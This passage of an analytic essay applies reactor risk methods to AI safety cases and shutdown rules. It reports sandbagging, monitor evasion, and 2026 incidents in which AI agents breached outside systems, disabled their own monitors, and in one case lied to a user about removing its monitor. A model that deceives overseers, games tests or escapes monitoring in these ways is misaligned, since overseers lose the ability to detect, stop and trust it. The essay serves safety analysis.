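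Independence is also doubtful here. Monitoring matters only if the system can copy itself, and a system that can do so is probably better than average at avoiding a monitor. If the monitor misses 30 percent of such a system's harmful actions instead of 5 percent, the result is about 6 percent, even if staff respond perfectly to every alarm. The analyst needs the monitor's failure rate against systems that can copy themselves, just as the reactor analyst needs the failure rate of feed and bleed after the standby pumps have failed.

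### Limits for reactors and thresholds for AI

An estimate is useful for a decision only if there is a limit to compare it with. The NRC adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. One is that a nearby resident's risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in other kinds of accident. Analysts usually use a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

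The NRC also has guidelines for changes to existing plants. It considers an increase in CDF very small if it is less than 1 in a million per reactor-year. An owner can ask for an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total CDF is below 1 in 10,000, and the NRC normally won't consider a larger increase.

AI developers have mostly used a different kind of rule. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes its general form: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay the model until they are ready. In its main example, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguards must ensure that consumers can't easily get this help from the model.

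Such a threshold depends on what the model can do and doesn't include a frequency. Two models with the same ability would fall under the same rule even if one had a hundred users and the other a hundred million. The word "easy" also makes the success condition ambiguous, because a trick that takes an expert a week to find takes everyone else a minute to use once the expert publishes it.

These rules make practical sense because a developer can test for an ability before release, while any estimate of how often it would lead to a catastrophe would be little better than a guess. People who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree on what to do if the ability appears. But someone has to decide how much ability is too much. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined mainly Anthropic's first framework and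 found that its numerical thresholds lacked a rigorous justification. The reactor limits also contain value judgments, but the NRC can compare them with other risks that people face.

Clymer and colleagues suggest an approach closer to the nuclear one, with lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes. They borrow a chart from aviation that has five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and marks the unacceptable combinations. On such a chart, the acceptable probability could be higher for an outcome that kills 10 to 100 people than for one in which humanity permanently loses control to AI.

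Another approach is to count only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Clymer and colleagues use a baseline of this kind when they define an AI system as causing a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the AI. This is reasonable for one model, since withholding it does little good if the same help is available elsewhere. But when the baseline includes other companies' models, small increases can accumulate into a large one. If the annual probability of some attack is 1 percent and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten models the probability is 2.6 percent.

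The NRC's guidelines for plant changes also measure an increase in risk, but they combine it with a limit on the plant's total risk. An AI company can't enforce a limit on the total risk from its competitors' models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his September 2026 commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least give them a common baseline.

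### Caution when the system may recognize a test

Unlike a pump, an AI system may behave differently when it is being watched. Clymer and colleagues warn that advanced systems might deliberately perform badly in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can't test directly whether a model would help to build a biological weapon, so it uses safer substitutes, such as a set of questions about the subject. A low score could mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that it is withholding them.

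Suppose that 20 percent of models like the one under test have the dangerous ability, and that the test detects it nine times out of ten when the model does its best. It never raises a false alarm. If a model passes, the probability that it has the ability anyway is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percent. Now suppose that a third of the capable models would hide the ability successfully. The test then misses 40 percent of capable models, and the probability after a pass is 9 percent. Even a test that caught every honest model would leave it at 7.7 percent. Extra questions reduce the error from an imperfect test but not the error from a dishonest model.

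The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. If the model still can't do the task after training on human demonstrations, it probably lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues regard this as the best current check but list several ways it could fail. The examples may be too few or too similar, or the model may do the task by a different method from the one people demonstrated. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training.

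Sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability, can also make a cautious test misleading. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing a model on easier versions of a dangerous task, because a model that fails even these seems to have a wide margin of safety. But a sandbagging model can fail the easier versions too, and its margin would appear wider the more ability it hides.

A control argument makes the cautious assumption that some of the AI systems will pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe. This avoids relying on their good behavior in tests, and it suits a developer who wants to know whether the barriers are strong enough. The assumption is less useful for comparing two models, because if the calculation treats both as hostile, better training can't lower the calculated risk. The developer may then see little reason to pay for better training. The reactor analyst who assumed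 that feed and bleed always fails had the same problem when the owner asked about the relief valves.

A trustworthiness argument depends on the AI system behaving well when nobody is watching. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that future AI systems must keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. A test provides little evidence that a system will do this if the system recognizes that it is being tested.

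Caution about one danger can also create another. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a developer penalizes any reasoning that mentions cheating, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it, and staff would lose one of their best warnings. Fine-tuning a model on dangerous tasks to test it is also risky, since a successful test may produce a copy more dangerous than the original.

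Making a monitor more sensitive may catch more harmful actions, but it can also produce so many false alarms that staff become more likely to dismiss a real one. Suppose the AI agents in a training run take a million actions a day, almost all of them harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day, or one every minute and a half.

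### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

Some of these concerns appear in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026. It concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

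The guidelines cover technical safeguards, management and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical safeguards include cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating and keeping unalterable records of the agents' actions. Developers should measure how often models recognize that they are being tested and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The programs that score a model during training should not see its reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. OpenAI also recommends using partly trained models to attack its own containment, but only after a safety analysis, since the attack could succeed.

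Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training") describes the management rules. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for holes in its argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must begin pausing every run that depends on the case.

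The vetoes work like a one-of-three criterion, because a single reviewer who spots a serious flaw can stop the run. If each reviewer independently missed such a flaw one time in five, all three would miss it only once in 125 cases. But they read the same document and work for the same company, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The dissenting report may help more than a fourth reviewer would, if its author can find information the training team left out.

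The clearest success condition in the guidelines is that a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time. Neither Bu nor the Indian Express gives the length of that deadline. The rule also doesn't require anyone to deal with the alarm, so a tired employee who clicked a button in time would satisfy it while the agent carried on.

Feakins and colleagues criticize separate safety cases for separate stages, because a choice made in training can create a hazard that appears only in use. The proposal answers part of this objection by requiring an argument before training continues, but it doesn't cover deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's released models and, in some cases, the risk that models in internal use will get around oversight.

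By November, OpenAI had begun to connect the stages of model development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. After that, it relies more on the model's training and on limits built into the product. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI expects other layers of protection to help if one fails, but a single cause can weaken several layers at once, just as one bad batch of fuel can stop several diesel generators. A model that learned to conceal its reasoning could both weaken the monitoring and distort the results of safety tests.

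Mowshowitz thought the September guidelines might not be enough, but would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them. Outsiders will be able to partly check whether it does. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four independent organizations, though he considers their access narrower than the company's chief executive had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

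The first two claims are that training did not encourage subversion and that strong tests do not provoke it. The third is that models have not attempted it during internal use. This claim covers only past use and depends on whether the monitoring would have caught an attempt. The last claim is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. To use it in a safety case, OpenAI would have to specify who or what would detect the reasoning and how much time that would leave to stop the model.

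## Stopping an AI system in time: developers' rules, incident reports and a worked condition

An alarm prevents harm only if the AI system stops soon enough afterward. In August 2026, about a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company published a rule that includes time limits.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or short piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless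 they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Some press reports made the pause sound automatic. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a process is "immediately halted" if staff can't clear the alarm in 30 minutes, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the run stops. OpenAI wrote that people pause the run, and its post mentions no mechanism that would stop it if they were slow or absent. The two 30-minute periods, which Fortune (2026) reported correctly, are consecutive, so a run could continue for an hour after the monitoring detected a problem without anyone missing a target. That hour doesn't include the time before detection.

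The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all tool use by the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Only the highest-priority alerts page the teams, so if a serious event is rated too low, the second 30 minutes never start.

Other commitments are less specific about time. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 counts the inability to shut down a model as a loss of control. Its incident response section commits the company to contain incidents "if necessary" and to meet legal deadlines for reporting them, but sets no deadline for stopping the model. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026). Such a pause gives a developer time to repair its safeguards but doesn't limit how long a misbehaving agent can run before anyone intervenes.

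### Pausing first or asking first

OpenAI's August rule lets a run continue unless someone pauses it, whereas a default to halt stops the run unless someone confirms that the alarm is false. The two rules give the same result when staff respond promptly and correctly, but opposite results when nobody responds. Pressurized-water reactors use the safer kind of default for their control rods. Electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop and end the chain reaction.

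Suppose that after a genuine alarm, staff fail to reach a decision in time on one occasion in ten. When they do decide, they wrongly dismiss the alarm one time in twenty, and the command to stop the run fails one time in fifty. These numbers are invented. If a person must order the stop, the probability that the run continues is

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.16.

With a default to halt, a missing decision no longer matters, and the probability falls to

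1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.05) × 0.98 = 0.064.

The default helps only when staff are late or absent. Staff can still dismiss a real alarm, and they did something close to that before the Hugging Face attack. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The August rule is stricter because staff must show that the alarm is false, not just judge the activity tolerable. If that rule had applied in June and the alert had received the highest priority, staff could not have met the standard, because the activity was real.

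Halting by default makes false alarms more disruptive. If a run has two false alarms a day and staff take 30 minutes to clear each one, pausing first stops the run for an hour a day, or about 4 percent of the running time. This disruption is modest for research, because the developer can usually save the state of a training run and resume it later. It may be much greater for an agent that runs a customer's service, where an abrupt stop could itself do damage.

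OpenAI told two House Democrats in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities," according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. A safety case can't take credit for capabilities that are still being developed.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, noted that the European Union had been able since August to order a model withdrawn from its market. Such an order can end sales in Europe, but it isn't the same as stopping a process in a developer's laboratory. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes several American proposals and the doubts about them. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system,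 while a competing Senate bill would leave control of shutdown with the companies. California's governor has told state officials to advance a kill switch and check regularly that it works. When a government controls the shutdown, an official has to learn of the danger and decide what to do before the company can begin, which adds to the time needed.

### What OpenAI tested in July

Stopping a system in time also depends on what its monitor can detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took actions that its users had not allowed, and OpenAI paused access. The company then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session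 and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. The pause doesn't require the user's approval, but the user who can lift it also wants the work finished.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be "low-severity." The post doesn't give the number of situations, the number of misses or the scale that the judges used. It gives three examples of low-severity misses:

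- The model started a coding session with fewer restrictions than its task required.
- It explored other machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on one machine, but the command timed out.

In the last two examples, some of what the model attempted failed. If the judges rated those attempts by their results, the test is weaker evidence about a model that is more capable or luckier. A stricter standard would rate an attempt by the harm it could have done if it had succeeded. Without a published scale, an outsider can't tell which standard the judges applied, or whether "all misses were low-severity" reflects a good monitor or lenient ratings.

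The test has other limits. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its misbehavior in the replays, and a replay in which it behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor catches misbehavior. The situations also came from failures that staff already knew about. Even if the monitor had caught all of 20 serious cases, the true miss rate for similar cases could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The post doesn't report how long after a harmful action the pause came, so it provides some evidence about detection but none about whether a stop would come soon enough.

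OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That statement covers one model's internal use and depends on what the monitoring could detect.

### How long detection and stopping took

The incidents of 2026 provide a few measured times. The most complete record is from September 20, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. The table's clock times come from DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* ("The situation is serious"), a Turkish news report based on OpenAI's account. The 10:32 row applies OpenAI's August rule to those times.

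| Time | Event | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent gets its first reply from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring issues a highest-priority alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A reviewer acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 10:32 | Staff should have paused the run by now | 42 |
| 12:34 | Staff end the run by hand | 164 |

Detection and acknowledgment both beat the targets in the August rule. But the run did not stop automatically, Stan reports, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff ended it two hours after the rule's deadline. Eight days later, OpenAI proposed an automatic pause for alarms that nobody acknowledges in time. That would not have helped here, because someone acknowledged this alarm after three minutes.

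The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a shorter delay on July 28, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. The time from the first unauthorized action to containment was longer.

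In the Hugging Face attack, stopping time hardly mattered because detection took so long. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Even an automatic halt one second after detection would have come days after the attack ended.

These cases are too few to give a distribution of stopping times. They are also not a random sample, because people write reports when something goes wrong, and a run that staff stopped in two minutes may never appear in the news. The cases can still refute an assumption about how quickly a run can be stopped. A safety case that allows five minutes for halting a run has to give a reason why its procedure would work better than the one on September 20.

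### Stating the condition in four parts

A reactor's success criterion specifies equipment, a deadline, a duration and human help. A criterion for stopping an AI system can use the same parts, except that the state the stop must reach replaces the equipment.

**State.** Stopping one process may leave others running. In the Hugging Face attack, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) investigated, OpenAI agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board. The stop must therefore cover every process the system has started, including other agents working for it. Passwords and access keys keep working after a process ends, so staff must revoke any that the system could have used or passed on. They must also account for copies of the model. Large models run in several data centers, designed to keep operating if any one is lost, and the developer may not control them all. If someone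 has taken a copy outside the company, turning off every machine the developer owns will not achieve the required state.

**Deadline.** The stop has to come before irreversible harm, and the time available depends on what the system is doing. Deleting a backup might take seconds, and copying a very large file out of a building might take hours. OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face incident that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves." The condition must also specify which event the time is measured from. On September 20 the stop took 164 minutes from the first outside reply, 152 from the alert and 149 from the acknowledgment. Harm depends on the time from the first outside reply, but staff can measure the other two more easily.

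A halted agent should stay halted until someone has found the cause and approved a restart. Software that manages large computing jobs often restarts one that has stopped unexpectedly, so the agent could be running again a minute later. Stopping it for a fixed period would have the same weakness as the 24-hour mission time in a reactor model, because the danger might still be there when the period ends.

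**Human help.** The condition has to specify who must notice the alarm, who may decide to stop the system and who can carry out the stop. As with reactor operators, these people must be able to act within the time available. The developer has to measure how long they take, using the staff who would be on duty. The alerts of June 27 and September 20 both came on a weekend.

A condition that covers all four parts might read: "Within ten minutes of the first action outside the permitted environment, every process started by the system has stopped, its access no longer works and staff have accounted for all copies. This state lasts until two named people outside the training team approve a restart. The halt needs no human decision." Ten minutes is a placeholder. Accounting for copies could easily take days, and if it does, the developer needs either a separate condition with a later deadline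 or a barrier that prevents copying.

### A 60-minute rule with numbers

Suppose a developer promises to stop a dangerous action within 60 minutes. Detection takes 10 minutes on average and follows an exponential distribution, like the outages in the simplified diesel example. Staff then review the alarm for 30 minutes and take 5 minutes to halt the run. All of these figures are invented. The developer keeps its promise if detection takes no more than 25 minutes, which has a probability of

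1 − e^(−25/10) = 0.92.

A safety case could truthfully report that the stop meets its deadline 92 percent of the time. The deadline, however, has no connection with the harm. Suppose that irreversible harm also arrives after an exponentially distributed time, counted from the same moment and independent of the detection time. If d is the average detection time, r the fixed time for review and halting, and h the average time until harm, the probability that the stop comes first is

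P = h/(h + d) × e^(−r/h).

The fraction is the probability that detection comes before the harm. The exponential term is the probability that the harm then holds off for another r minutes. With harm after 20 minutes on average, the result is

20/30 × e^(−35/20) = 0.12.

| Procedure | Stopped within 60 minutes | Stopped before harm, 20-minute average | Stopped before harm, 240-minute average |
|---|---|---|---|
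| 30-minute review, then 5 minutes to halt | 92% | 12% | 83% |
| Automatic halt one minute after detection | 99.7% | 63% | 96% |

The review removes most of the protection against fast harms but relatively little of the protection against slow ones, where it may be worth keeping to avoid false alarms. With the review in place, halving the average detection time to 5 minutes would raise the chance of stopping a fast harm only from 12 to 14 percent. Skipping the review and keeping the 5-minute halt would raise it to 52 percent. A developer with a limited budget should therefore find out which delay is longest before paying for a better monitor.

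Once the halt is automatic, detection time becomes the main limit. Even an instant halt would stop only 67 percent of the fast harms, because the rest happen before the monitor detects anything. To reach 90 percent with a one-minute halt, the developer would have to cut the average detection time to just over a minute. For harms this fast, the developer would probably do better to block the action in advance or make it reversible, for example by keeping backups that the system can't alter or delete.

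The September 20 stop took 164 minutes. A stop that always took that long would come before about half of the harms that take an average of 240 minutes to occur, and before roughly 1 in 3,600 of those that take an average of 20 minutes.

The shape of the distribution also affects these results. Under an exponential distribution, about 5 percent of the fast harms arrive within the first minute. If the harm always took exactly 20 minutes, the automatic halt would succeed 85 percent of the time instead of 63 percent, and the procedure with a review would never succeed. The automatic halt is far better under both assumptions, so a developer could rely on the comparison even though the percentages are uncertain.

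Averaging fast and slow harms together is a more serious mistake. Suppose that half of the possible harms take 20 minutes on average and the other half take 240. The review procedure stops 12 percent of the fast harms and 83 percent of the slow ones, or 47 percent overall. An analyst who put the combined average of 130 minutes into the formula would get 71 percent. As with the average outage curve and the hurricane, a single average hides the cases in which the safeguard does badly.

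### Missed detections and shared causes

The calculation so far assumes that the monitor eventually detects every harmful action. If it never detects 10 percent of them, every probability in the table falls by a tenth. The automatic halt then stops 57 percent of the fast harms and 86 percent of the slow ones. With a review, the promise to stop within 60 minutes is kept 83 percent of the time.

The miss rate may be higher for a model that can conceal its aims. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that monitoring a model's reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent." A developer who measured the 10 percent miss rate on a less capable model should not assume it applies to the next one.

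Adding a second monitor helps if the two fail for different reasons. If each independently misses 10 percent of harmful actions, both miss only 1 percent. If a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as reliance on the same written reasoning, both miss about 2.6 percent. As with the standby pumps, a third monitor of the same kind would add little. On September 20 a second system was monitoring for unusual network activity, but it did not cover the environment in which the agent was running, so a fault tree that credited it would have overstated the protection.

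A cause that disables the monitor and the halt together is worse. If this happens in 5 percent of incidents, the developer can stop at most 95 percent of harmful actions in time, however fast and sensitive its monitor becomes. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation need to be independent of one another.

Two incidents in October show how an AI system can be the shared cause. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3 an OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor during a coding job and told its user that it hadn't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that neither run stopped automatically. Neither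 incident received the highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately.

The monitor in the first case kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it flagged the behavior. In the other case, the user asked the agent directly and got a false answer, so the human check failed along with the automatic one. OpenAI said it couldn't yet explain the behavior. The agents may have followed other instructions too eagerly, or they may tend to avoid monitoring. The explanation matters for predicting what they will do next, but either way people don't get the alert they need to stop the agent.

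Help Net Security also reports several cases in which an agent that was itself monitored launched new software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that falls short. This would make stopping the default when monitoring is missing. The plan would need an enforcement mechanism that the agents can't change.

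Outside reviewers have found similar weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The reviewers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

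### How many successful tests are enough

A developer might try to bypass these arguments by testing the whole stop many times. Suppose it wants to show that the stop fails less than once in a thousand occasions. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.001, the developer needs enough tests that a system with p = 0.001 would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

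0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,995.

The developer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Roughly, n successes in a row support a failure rate below 3/n. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4,700 tests with no other failures. If the developer repairs the system after a failure, it is testing a changed system and, strictly speaking, must start again from zero.

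Each test must cover the whole condition, because three thousand on-time alarms provide no evidence about whether access then stops or whether staff can find every copy. A full drill that includes a 30-minute review takes much longer than a test of the monitor, which is a practical reason for developers to prefer automatic halts.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the developer writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, the developer has 30 independent tests, not 3,000. Thirty successes are only enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. Slightly rewording a scenario doesn't add an independent test if every version exercises the same part of the monitor.

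Even 3,000 independent tests support a conclusion only about situations like those tested. That is often enough for a pump, but an AI system may choose its actions in response to the safeguards. Suppose that a stop procedure fails in one situation out of 10,000, and the developer draws its test situations at random. The procedure has a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and the developer's conclusion that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand random situations would be correct. But if a model searches for the weak point and finds it half the time, the procedure will fail in half of the cases where the model searches.

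OpenAI's long-running model is a real example of this concern. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, while the new one kept trying for an hour until it found a weakness, so test results from the earlier models would have been a poor guide to its behavior. OpenAI warned that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system. A model that recognizes a test could also behave well throughout the 3,000 trials and differently afterward.

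Developers can respond by including a determined attacker in the test. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own AI containment. The attacks uncovered unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming frontier training on October 1. Finding a flaw this way is more useful than another thousand routine successes because it shows the developer what to repair. When the attackers find nothing, the inference is weaker and applies only to systems that are no better at searching than the attackers were and have no more time to search.
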